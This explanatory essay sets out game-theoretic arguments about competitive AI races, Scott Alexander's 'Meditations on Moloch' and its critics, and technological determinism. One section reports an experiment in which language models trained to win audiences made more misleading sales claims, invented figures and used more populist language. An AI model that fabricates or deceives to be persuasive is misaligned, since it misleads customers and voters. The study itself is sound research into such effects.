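# Moloch, competitive races and whether humans can choose not to build a technology

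## The argument that AI cannot be stopped, and the objection to it

Moloch is a name for competition that makes everyone in it give up something they value, although none of them wants the result. Scott Alexander gave the word this meaning in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". The name comes from an old legend about people who sacrificed their children to a god called Moloch. Liv Boeree, a poker champion who now works on game theory and catastrophic risk, retold the legend in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023). In her version, the worshippers sacrificed what they loved most because they wanted to win wars. Boeree counted the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, among the modern cases. Google DeepMind once had no competitors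 in the field. Then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta entered, and Boeree said the growing competition pushed companies to put more of their resources into progress and less into safety.

Many people infer from pictures like this one that companies or governments will build advanced AI whatever anyone prefers. Others object that people build technologies, and that whether to build this one is a question about what people ought to do. Both sides use a little game theory, and the disagreement is hard to follow without it.

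### Coordination failure and the prisoner's dilemma

A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone than another they could have reached by acting together. Suppose each household around a lake can either dump its garbage in the water or drive it to a landfill, which is less convenient. One more can of garbage makes no noticeable difference to the lake, so each household is better off dumping, whatever its neighbours do. But when they all dump, the lake turns foul, and every household would rather they had all used the landfill and kept the lake clean.

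The lake example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). It doesn't require anyone to be malicious. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on labour markets and AI governance, points out that such failures can emerge even when everyone involved understands the collective problem. Explaining the situation to the households would therefore not be enough to clean up the lake.

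The best-known model of this trap has two players. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same deal. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they get longer sentences than if both had kept silent. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. It is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who were studying strategy at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the prison story.

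*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the same structure to set out the case for an AI race, then argues against it. Two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff, then B's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters here.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

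If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing in either case, and since the table is symmetrical, so does B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

That result is the table's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Both players would do better if both held back, but that is not an equilibrium, because either player could then raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by no longer holding back.

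Real people do not always end up both defecting. In 1950 Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not always defect. John Nash, for whom this kind of equilibrium is named, replied that the experiment was not evidence against defecting when people play only once. It is fair to ask whether building advanced AI is more like one round or a hundred, which cannot be determined from the payoff table.

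### The assurance game, in which trust is enough

A small change in the payoffs produces a very different game. Two hunters can go after a stag, which takes both of them, or either can go off alone and catch a hare. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares goes home with nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these typical payoffs:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
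|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now A's best choice depends on B. If B hunts stag, A gets 4 for hunting stag and 3 for hunting hare. If B hunts hare, A gets 0 for hunting stag and 3 for hunting hare. The game has two equilibria, both hunting stag or both hunting hare, and both hunters prefer the first. Writers call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Each player wants to cooperate if the other will, and to defect otherwise.

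The difference matters because it determines what could stop the players from racing. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B cooperating, and now treat the numbers as measures of how much each outcome is worth. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 3*p* from holding back and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 2, from racing. The second figure is larger for every possible *p*, so A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will cooperate. Holding back becomes the better choice only if the payoffs change, for example through a penalty larger than the gain from racing.

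In the stag hunt, A expects 4*p* from hunting the stag, where *p* is the probability that B hunts it too, and a sure 3 from the hare. A should therefore hunt the stag if *p* is above 75 per cent, which means A has to trust B but doesn't have to be certain. If the stag were worth 10 to each hunter, the threshold would fall to 30 per cent.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, rest much of their case on this last feature. They argue that a race between the United States and China to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, is an assurance game. Because a race could bring war or an AI that nobody controls, both states would do much better if both stopped than if both raced. In their view, inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each side enough confidence to stop. Inspections only let each state see what the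 other is doing, without changing the payoffs. They would not help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because a state that knew its rival was complying would still gain by cheating.

Players in an assurance game can still fail to cooperate. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and treats both choices as equally likely, expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so he sensibly hunts the hare. Cooperation is even harder in larger groups. If ten households share a lake that a single polluter would spoil, and each has an even and independent chance of not polluting, the chance that all nine of a household's neighbours keep the lake clean is one in 512.

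### The inevitability argument in five steps

People seldom write the argument out in full. Laid out in order, it goes like this:

1. Advanced AI gives a large advantage to whoever has it.
2. Several parties can build it, and none of them can stop the others.
3. So each party does best to build it, whatever the others do.
4. So somebody will build it.
5. So it is idle to ask whether to build it. Only how to build it matters.

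The advantage in step 1 is mostly money for companies, but the usual claim about states is stronger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the belief that AGI would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, by military force if necessary. A government that believes this will not want another state to build AGI first.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies competing to build powerful AI, makes most of this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The recipe for powerful AI is very simple, he writes, and if one company declines to follow it, others will get there nearly as fast. He expects authoritarian countries to carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law. He sees no way to persuade those countries to stop when the technology is so valuable and nobody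 could enforce a deal. He still sees a choice about how fast and how carefully to build it, and he wants democracies to deny their rivals advanced chips for a few years and use the time gained to take more care.

Step 4, a forecast, follows from step 3, a claim about each party's interest, only if the parties see their interest and act on it, and nobody changes the game first, for instance by penalizing racing. The forecast is easily confused with what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call AGI Racing, the view that some state, usually the United States, *should* speed up to reach AGI first. That view is advice, and a person could reject it while accepting the forecast with regret.

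### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Step 4 has no date or conditions, so people who agree that AI is "inevitable" may mean quite different things.

The weakest claim is that advanced AI will come eventually. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, thinks this is close to empty, because almost anything will happen over the whole future of humanity, including human extinction. The claim doesn't settle what to do this year. Borretti observes that nobody treats the fact that everyone dies someday as a reason to die today.

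A second claim is that the technology will come soon. Borretti suggests attaching a number, so that "5-inevitable" means inevitable within five years. People can then debate the claim and eventually check whether it was right. But a confident forecast can be true because of what people will choose. I may be sure that the households will pollute the lake this summer and also sure that a large fine would stop them.

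The strongest claim is that advanced AI will come whatever anyone does. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make this claim about technology in general, which they expect humanity to develop in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a path that human choices do little to alter.

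### Two forms of the choice objection

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, summed up the case for inevitability in 2019 when he told the *New York Times* that "technology happens because it is possible." He was deliberately echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The journalist Garrison Lovely responded to the remark in a 2025 *Guardian* article, *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course*. Its subheading is a reworking of Altman's sentence: "Technology happens because people make it happen."

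That reply is the choice objection, and it can mean two things.

The objection can mean that the argument is factually wrong at step 3 or step 4. Katzke and Futerman attack step 3. Steps 1 and 2 can both hold in an assurance game, where each side is free to race and neither can prevent the other, but neither gains by racing if the other holds back. Step 3 follows only if being the only one to build is better than nobody building. They deny this for superintelligence, arguing that even the winner of a race would run a serious risk of losing control of what it built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also deny that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. Both pairs argue from the self-interest of states, as the case for racing does, and need no moral premise.

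Borretti disputes step 4 and, to some extent, step 2. By Borretti's count, only two companies are at the frontier, both in the same city, and each small advance costs them hundreds of billions of dollars. Rich countries have already regulated nuclear power almost out of existence and made it hard to build a house. Borretti reasons that they can therefore also stop a handful of very visible AI projects.

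The other form of the objection grants, at least for the sake of argument, that somebody will build advanced AI, but denies that step 5 follows. A prediction about what will happen doesn't settle what people ought to do, which philosophers call a normative question. In the lake example, a householder may know for certain that her neighbours will dump their garbage tonight. Even if she can predict the state of the water, it still makes sense for her to ask whether she should dump hers and whether the neighbours are doing wrong.

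*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper on the long-term value of general intelligence, asks whether humans should build AGI at all. Most work on the ethics of AGI concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals that fit human values. The paper argues that the question of whether to build AGI comes first, and that work on alignment takes an answer to it for granted. The paper does not conclude that governments should ban AGI, but it puts the burden of proof on those who want to build it to show that the risks are manageable.

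Many objectors make both a factual point and a moral one. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, said on a Carnegie Council podcast that technology reflects deliberate human decisions about what to build and who benefits. She was partly correcting a factual claim and partly reminding listeners who is answerable. In the essay Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre calls on humanity to close the gates to AGI and superintelligence, and to open them later only with strong safety guarantees and after a global dialogue. His demand assumes both that humanity can close them and that it should.

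It still helps to keep the two apart, because answering one does not answer the other. Proving that the AI race is a true prisoner's dilemma would defend step 3 but would not answer the normative question. If the race turned out to be an assurance game, two governments that trusted each other completely would still have to decide whether they wanted the technology.

The forecast can affect the choice, because believing that AI cannot be stopped may help make it true. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of predictions about technology, concludes that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found something similar in the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses often spoke as though the development of AI were unavoidable.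 Altman never quite said so, but his testimony left open only when and how companies would release it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who shared the assumption, concluded that attempts to pause AI development were unfeasible.

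## Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch"

Alexander (2014) wrote *Meditations on Moloch* to explain why people keep up systems they all hate. He published the essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 30 July 2014. Its imagery suits the inevitability argument well, but Alexander ends with a plan to build a superintelligence instead.

"Meditations on Moloch" starts from the second part of Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Alexander reads it as an answer to the question of what gives us prisons, smokestacks and asylums when the world could be fair and people could be happy. Ginsberg's answer is Moloch, which many critics take to mean capitalism. Alexander thinks capitalism is only part of it.

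He then retells a joke from the *Principia Discordia*, a mock-religious text. A man complains to the goddess that people everywhere are hurting one another. She asks what is wrong with that if it's what they want to do. He says that nobody wants it and everybody hates it. She answers, "Oh. Well, then stop." Her reply is the choice objection in its shortest form, and most of the essay is about why Alexander thinks stopping is so hard. He doesn't believe in a literal demon. To show that the system has no will, and that nobody in it is getting what they want, he writes about it as though it had one.

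Alexander's first illustration is a country with two rules. The first requires everyone to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day. The second requires everyone to kill anyone who breaks, criticizes or fails to enforce either rule. Every citizen obeys out of fear of the others. They would all be better off if they stopped together, but the others would kill whoever stopped first.

### Fish farms, rats and armies

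Alexander then gives fourteen real or nearly real examples. The most precise is about fish farmers, which he had used before in a critique of libertarianism. A lake holds a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, they earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. José Luis Ricón repeats these figures in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, on the blog Nintil.

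Then a farmer called Steve disconnects his filter and earns $999, while the others earn $699. They notice, and disconnect theirs too. Later they try a voluntary pact, which collapses in the same way when one farmer ignores it. The farmers are in a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. However many others are polluting, a farmer gains $299 by disconnecting, because he saves $300 and loses $1 to dirtier water. He also costs the other farms $999 between them. Once 301 farms have disconnected, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone filtered, but each would still lose $299 by reconnecting.

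The rat example is based on the economist Malthus's argument that population grows until it outruns the food supply. A few rats reach an island full of food, where they live long lives, make art and have a dozen children each. Within a few generations there are ten thousand rats, which is all the island can feed, and from then on part of every generation dies. One group gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die, so its share of the population grows until no rat makes art, and any group that takes it up again dies out. The advantage can be very small. If the rats without art start as 1 per cent of the population, and their ratio to the artists rises by 5 per cent each generation, they will pass 99 per cent in about 190 generations. If some rats work out that the food is about to run out and ration themselves, greedier rats will replace them.

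This mechanism differs from the one on the lake, where Steve looks at the numbers and makes a decision. No rat has to decide anything. A rat is free to keep making art, but rats that do so leave fewer descendants, so their way of life won't last.

The third example is the arms race. Alexander estimates that large countries spend between 5 and 30 per cent of their budgets on defence, which in peacetime only takes money away from infrastructure, health and education. But a country that spends too little risks invasion by a neighbour that spends more. The best outcome would be for no country to have an army, but no country can bring that about alone.

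Alexander treats all of these as one kind of trap, but their incentives differ. The fish farmers face a prisoner's dilemma, while the electric-shock country is in an assurance game, since a citizen gains nothing by continuing once the others have stopped. An arms race could be either, depending on whether each government arms only because it fears its neighbour or would also like to conquer a disarmed one. Calling both cases Moloch hides this difference, which matters most to someone trying to stop such a trap.

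The other examples include a sweatshop owner who would lose to cheaper rivals if he paid more, and cancer cells that crowd out healthy ones. In the last four examples (education, science, corporate subsidies and the US Congress), Alexander thinks the competition is too mild to reduce people to subsistence and only keeps anyone from fixing an obvious fault. For instance, a scientist who adopts stricter statistics on her own gains nothing and gets less striking results than her colleagues.

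### Trading a value for an advantage

Alexander calls the general pattern a multipolar trap. People compete for something, and one of them finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else they care about. That competitor pulls ahead. The rest copy the move or drop out, and soon those who remain are back where they started relative to one another, but without the thing they gave up. The process repeats when someone finds something else to give up.

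Ricón objects that several of Alexander's examples don't fit. Nobody gives up a value in the prisoner's dilemma, for instance. In a dollar auction, the losing bidder also pays, so people can end up bidding $10 for a dollar. The players mostly fail to see where the rules lead, and one person explaining this might stop it. Ricón sorts the cases into ignorance, irrationality, bad incentives and the quirks of human biology, and thinks Moloch seems so large because Alexander groups them together. This seems right, and it matters for AI because explaining a problem can help when people don't understand it, but doesn't change their incentives.

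In his best-known comparison, Alexander says that someone who knows a society's incentives can predict its institutions by assuming that people follow those incentives, just as someone who knows the terrain can predict a river's course by assuming that water obeys gravity. The idea came to him on a rooftop in Las Vegas. He writes that no philosophy he could think of would endorse building the city, but that it was implicit in human psychology, economics and local regulation before it was built.

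This is the closest the essay comes to technological determinism. Alexander allows that people can dig canals, meaning change the incentives, but adds that they do so only when they have an incentive to. That condition makes the claim very hard to test, because any reform can count as proof that somebody had an incentive. Ricón answers that people can want to solve a shared problem simply because they want it solved. He also doubts that incentives alone determine outcomes, arguing that Finland's incentives, moved to Liberia, would not produce a Nordic country.

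### Four brakes, and what technology does to them

If this process were all there was, life would already be unbearable. Alexander names four things that hold it back.

The first is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the creatures that find it have plenty to eat until others arrive and multiply. Alexander thinks humanity is in a similar period now, with wealth growing faster than population, and that people can pursue art, philosophy and love without losing to those who don't.

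Physical limits also restrain competition. In Alexander's example, owners who deny enslaved people food and sleep get less work out of them, so competition between owners stops short of the worst possible cruelty. Following the historian John Moes, he thinks slavery in the American South was unusually harsh and probably inefficient. Ricón cites the economic historian Robert Fogel for the opposite view, and adds that people can come to believe slavery is wrong and give it up even while it is profitable. Alexander does not list this possibility separately. It bears directly on whether people can decline a profitable technology, although ending slavery in the American South took a war.

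Competition can also happen to serve what people want. A coffee plantation struggling to survive still has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer conditions that Ethiopian workers will accept. Alexander stresses how easily this can change. If a pesticide raises the yield but makes customers sick, and they don't know about it, plantations will use it at the expense of customers' health. Wages fall if a baby boom brings five applicants for every job.

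The last restraint is coordination, which Alexander reduces to agreements and a way to enforce them. Governments have both, and so does a classroom where students shun anyone who cheats.

Alexander expects technology to weaken all four restraints on destructive competition. Drugs and tracking devices would let slave owners exploit people beyond today's physical limits. If minds can run on computers and copy themselves, they can multiply until they use up any surplus resources. If robots did all work better and more cheaply than people, companies would not need to please workers, and workers would have no money to spend as customers.

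Alexander is less one-sided about coordination. He grants that the internet helps people organize, but argues that coordination works only when the people doing it hold more than half of the force. A superintelligence, he says, would by definition hold more than everyone else. He also worries that people are building ways to trade that no government can trace or stop.

Alexander sees competition leading to one of two outcomes. The first, which Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned about, is a superintelligence that pursues some arbitrary goal, such as making paper clips, and destroys everything else in the process. The second draws on the economist Robin Hanson's description of a future economy of copied human minds. Alexander thinks the copies would edit out every desire that didn't help them compete, and perhaps eventually consciousness too.

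### The Gardener

For Alexander, the opposite of a trap is a garden, where one gardener decides what grows. A monarch seems to fit that role because he has already won and can ignore the incentives that drive everyone else. But he may turn out to be a tyrant like Stalin, and even a good monarch has neighbours. If he bans dangerous research in his own country, people elsewhere will continue it. His country can then be outcompeted, join the race, or spend more and more on walling itself off.

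Alexander concludes that the only lasting solution is a Gardener over the entire universe that wants what humans want. He thinks this is within reach because, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence*, once people can build a machine smarter than they are, it can build a smarter one, and so on. This could happen so quickly that the first machine to start may end up far ahead of everybody and able to suppress all competition permanently. Alexander thinks humanity would be doomed if several machines started at once, but that a single machine with human values would defeat Moloch.

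So Alexander treats superintelligence as the way out of the trap. He nowhere argues that nobody can refrain from building it. The passage on walled gardens comes nearest, but there he argues that a society which refrains alone is still in danger from the others. That is a claim about how little it would achieve by refraining, and it leaves open whether everyone could refrain together. Elsewhere he simply assumes that the thing is coming: "we are going to lift something to Heaven", he writes, and all that remains uncertain is what. That sentence is a forecast, and he gives no argument for it. (He came back to the subject of AI races in a 2026 post, "Against SURA".)

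The remedy also gives people more reason to race. If the first superintelligence rules permanently, whoever builds it decides whose values it has, which is a very strong reason to want to be first. This is the "decisive strategic advantage" from the inevitability argument, and it would belong to whoever designs the Gardener.

### Whether competition consumes everything

Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that Alexander has neither evidence nor a theoretical proof for his fear that competition will force our descendants to give up everything they value merely to exist. Hanson counters that competition has governed life on Earth for four billion years, and creatures with brains for half a billion, and he judges most of those lives to have been worth living. He credits competition with nearly everything that has gone well.

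Hanson is right that the essay contains no proof. Alexander shows that a certain kind of competition would consume every other value and that technology could bring real competition closer to that kind, but he doesn't show how close it will come. Still, Hanson's four-billion-year record is weaker evidence than it looks, because limits on competition were in place throughout, and Alexander's prediction is about what happens once technology has removed them.

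They also disagree about what would count as a loss. Hanson expects competition to keep changing what people want until our descendants value reproduction directly, and he is content with modest drift of this kind. For example, he doesn't think it would be terrible if people came to communicate by text and mostly lost interest in music. He certainly doesn't think it would be bad enough to justify staking everything on a single AI ruler that might decay, destroy itself or keep civilization from spreading. Alexander would presumably mind more. Whether he should is a normative question that evidence about evolution can't settle.

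Hanson recommends small trials as a way out of bad situations. People have usually thought of a solution already, and somebody needs to test it on a small scale until others want to join. That could work for the incompatible hospital records that Alexander complains about. An agreement that does nothing until everybody signs is harder to test this way.

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the fourteen examples and observes that the world mostly doesn't look like them. Most people die of something other than cancer. Coffee is rarely poisoned. Local governments regularly pass rules that businesses dislike, and the United States has complained for years that its allies spend too little on their armies.

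Mowshowitz thinks people who despair are picturing something close to perfect competition, which economists define as a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, full knowledge, and no transport costs or trade barriers. In such a market, the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit, so a seller who spends anything on a value that customers won't pay for goes out of business. In the sequel, *Perfect Competition*, he claims that such competition destroys all value except the one thing people compete on. Since plenty of value remains, he infers that competition must be imperfect.

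The first half of that claim is too strong, because in the textbook model buyers benefit greatly from low prices. Sellers lose the freedom to be generous. With that correction, the point still holds and is useful for thinking about AI companies. A firm with a lead or a healthy profit has room to give something up, and a few firms can reach an agreement more easily than a thousand fish farmers. But a prisoner's dilemma needs only two players, so the rarity of perfect competition can't show that the AI race is harmless.

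Mowshowitz also suspects that people often sacrifice what they value just to be seen doing so, when the sacrifice gains them almost nothing. He acknowledges that he has not yet justified this claim. If he is right, some apparent competitive pressure is closer to fashion, and people would lose little by ignoring it.

### How people get out of traps

Ricón is more interested in how people escape. He imagines someone in the electric-shock country saying over a family dinner that the system is mad. The others agree, since relatives don't kill one another, and the idea spreads from friend to friend until the rules collapse. This depends heavily on nobody being betrayed. If each conversation has a 98 per cent chance of staying secret, the chance that fifty all stay secret is only 36 per cent. Still, it is the right kind of solution for an assurance game.

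The fish farmers need a stronger remedy, so Ricón has them write a contract that binds nobody until all thousand have signed it. A court can then fine anyone who disconnects a filter. Signing is safe because a farmer owes nothing if others refuse to sign. Once everyone has signed, cheating is unprofitable if the fine is more than the $299 a month that a cheater gains.

A stubborn farmer might refuse to sign unless each of the others pays him. Ricón shows that the total stays at $700,000 a month whatever they pay, so only the division changes, and he leaves the courts to decide whether the farmer had a right to pollute. That may be optimistic, because the others earn nothing without a deal, so one holdout could demand nearly everything they stand to gain. If several farmers hold out, there may be no deal.

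A contract that a court can enforce is an agreement with enforcement, Alexander's fourth brake. Ricón has shown that this brake can work without a government running the fish farms, but not that it works without a court. No court can fine the United States or China for training a large model, and Amodei's doubt about stopping authoritarian countries was about this lack of enforcement.

More generally, Ricón complains that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish. He suggests that making them 95 per cent selfish would be enough, with one or two other small changes. In the lake example, a farmer who disconnects his filter gains $299 and costs the others $999, so he will keep it if he cares about a neighbour's dollar at least 30 per cent as much as his own. At 5 per cent, he counts the harm to the others as only about $50, and he disconnects. Without the contract, that much concern is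 too little on this lake, though it would be enough if the same waste harmed ten thousand farms, because he would then count the harm as about $500. Slight concern for others is therefore a stronger restraint when an action harms a great many people, as a disastrous AI would, but it can only restrain developers who believe that what they are building is harmful.

Some of his evidence comes from real rivals. Nuclear stockpiles have shrunk, some countries live happily without armies, and the United States does not invade Canada or Mexico, though neither could stop it. He cites research that found no race to the bottom in air pollution, though there is some evidence of one in labour regulation. He also retells Peter Thiel's story of PayPal and Elon Musk's company X.com, whose staff worked hundred-hour weeks to beat each other until early 2000. Unlike rats, the two companies could see what was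 coming, and when they began to fear a financial crash more than each other, they merged on equal terms.

Ricón and Mowshowitz both argue that people escape ordinary traps, but they make an exception for superintelligence. Ricón divides Alexander's problems into those that somebody knows how to solve and those that nobody does, and puts superintelligence and copied minds in the second group. Mowshowitz writes that the ordinary human ways of holding Moloch off would not work against an AGI. They concede that people might be helpless against such a machine once it exists. Neither says that competition will force anyone to build it, so their argument still applies to the decision whether to build it.

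### The danger in a single ruler

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who shares much of Alexander's worry about AI, objects to the Gardener. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he notes that Alexander first presents a hard trade-off between risking a Stalin with central authority and being stuck in every trap without it. By the end, Alexander has chosen central authority and called it the only way. Carlsmith concludes that Alexander is willing to run a substantial risk of Stalin.

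Whether that is reasonable depends on facts that Alexander doesn't establish. Carlsmith lists several: how badly goodness does in competition, even in the long run; how well minds smarter than ours would coordinate without a ruler; and where markets and technology would lead if left alone. If decency is only a small disadvantage, or if very intelligent agents are good at making agreements, there is much less reason to want a Gardener.

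He also thinks people have good reason to distrust anyone who wants total control, even someone with good intentions, because planned economies and redesigned cities have often gone wrong. He finds it awkward that people who fear AI describe it as grasping and bent on ruling the universe, then hope that something with their own values will rule it instead. On that view, the only thing wrong with the hostile AI is its values, and the traditions of checks and balances, pluralism and individual rights play no part.

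Carlsmith leaves open which threats would justify central control, and how much of it. But his objection weakens the essay's conclusion even for a reader who accepts everything Alexander says about multipolar traps, because a ruler that nobody can ever remove may be worse than the traps.

### An experiment in winning customers, votes and attention

After a decade in which the argument about Moloch rested on stories, El and Zou (2025) tested part of it on language models in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience with sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts of the article.

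For each item, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from character sketches, each picked the one they preferred. In the simpler method, El and Zou trained the model further on the message the majority picked. In the second, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of the two messages. They used 1,024 items per setting for training and a fresh 1,024 for testing.

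Afterwards the trained models competed against their original versions, where an even match would be 50 per cent. With text feedback, Llama beat that mark by 5.9 percentage points in sales, 4.9 in elections and 2.4 on social media. Qwen gained 0.5, 3.0 and 7.5 points. El and Zou then had another model, GPT-4o, check every message for specific faults. These are the percentages of messages with each fault, before and after training with text feedback:

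| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misleading claims | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Elections: figures not in the source | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media: figures not in the source | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

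Nine of the ten rates rose. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the listing didn't specify a material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing, though the figure in the article was "at least 78".

The paper's abstract makes the effect look tidier than it was. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but those results come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. The 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media does come from the same model and training method as the 7.5-point gain beside it. Qwen went from inventing figures in fewer than 2 per cent of posts to doing so in nearly 5 per cent. Llama invented fewer figures on social media and still won more often.

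When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and location, the models again became more persuasive, and again made more misleading sales claims and used more populist language. The frequency of invented figures in their campaign statements did not change on average, and they encouraged unsafe acts slightly less often.

El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. Thirty-eight participants made 925 choices between pitches from the trained and untrained Llama, and picked the trained version 56.2 per cent of the time. El and Zou treated these choices as independent, though each person made about two dozen, so the result is less certain than they calculated. It is still good evidence that the training made the pitches more persuasive to human readers.

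"Moloch's Bargain" doesn't show that lying made the models persuasive. Llama made about three more misleading pitches per thousand after training. Even if each one turned a certain loss into a win, together they would explain only about a third of a percentage point of its nearly six-point gain. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing. El and Zou call the deception a by-product, which fits the numbers better than the word "bargain" does. To find out whether honesty reduces sales, they would have to train another model to win while penalizing it for false claims, then measure how much less it improved. They leave such training to future work.

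The simulated audience chose based on the messages alone and could not check them against the source. This resembles Alexander's example of the hidden pesticide, where competition stops serving customers when they can't see what they are getting. El and Zou suggest that real users might discourage fabrication because they can look things up and punish it.

The experiment supports the first part of Alexander's pattern, that rewarding only success can erode a value nobody meant to give up, even under instructions to keep it. It does not test the part where rivals must copy the winner or disappear, because no model went out of business and no competitor had to respond. The models also could not decline to compete. El and Zou chose the contest and the reward, as a company would in real life.

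When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's paid service, OpenAI's system flagged the job as unsafe and rejected it, though it accepted the sales and social media jobs. OpenAI turned away paying work in a competitive market, but the researchers still ran the election task on Qwen and Llama, which anyone can download.

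## The claim that technology follows a fixed path: Mechanize's essay of 2025 and its critics

Alexander compared a society's institutions to a river that follows the terrain, though he allowed that people can dig canals. Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job in the economy, think people have less control. In "The future of AI is already written", published in October 2025, they use "inevitable" in its strongest sense and compare humanity to a stream rushing down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, they argue, but the water will eventually reach the valley floor.

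Scholars have argued about milder forms of this claim since the nineteenth century. Mechanize uses some of the same evidence, with fewer reservations.

### Heilbroner, Bostrom and Dafoe

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives a society feudal lords and the steam-mill gives it industrial capitalists. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) traces the modern debate to that remark. The economist Robert Heilbroner revived the debate among historians of technology.

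In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), Heilbroner found two questions in Marx's remark: whether technology develops in a fixed order, and whether a given technology produces a given kind of society. He answered yes to the first, arguing that technical progress follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", so a society must master electricity before it can reach nuclear power. He pointed out that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that technology seldom leaps ahead. Nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700, for example. He also thought many scientists could predict in general terms what would be possible in 25 or even 50 years.

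Heilbroner explained the order in which technologies appear by what people know and what they can make. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one needed large, accurately made iron cylinders. In the eighteenth century, James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder.

He called all this plausible but far from proven. People looking back over a sequence of inventions are tempted to think that each had to follow the last. The order also held only for societies that wanted to develop such technology, and incentives affected where they applied it. French and then English manufacturers tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method didn't catch on in either country because governments took no interest and there was no market incentive. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and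 labour was expensive.

Heilbroner was even more cautious about whether machines determine what kind of society people have, since the Soviet Union called itself socialist while using much the same technology as older capitalist countries. He ended by treating technological determinism as the problem of a particular period, when markets and science had sped up technical change but the means of controlling it were still rudimentary. On this view, people could one day control technology.

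In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed that, in the very long run, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. He named this the technological completion conjecture. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where people pour the sand determines which piles rise first, but the box fills up if they keep pouring.

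The conjecture sets no dates, and it concerns capabilities, whichever machines provide them. Bostrom accepts that research funding can bring some capabilities forward and that people may obtain a capability but never use it. He also names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though other research continues. Anyone who wants humanity to refuse a technology permanently is hoping for the second possibility. The conjecture is not evidence against that possibility, because it assumes that it won't happen.

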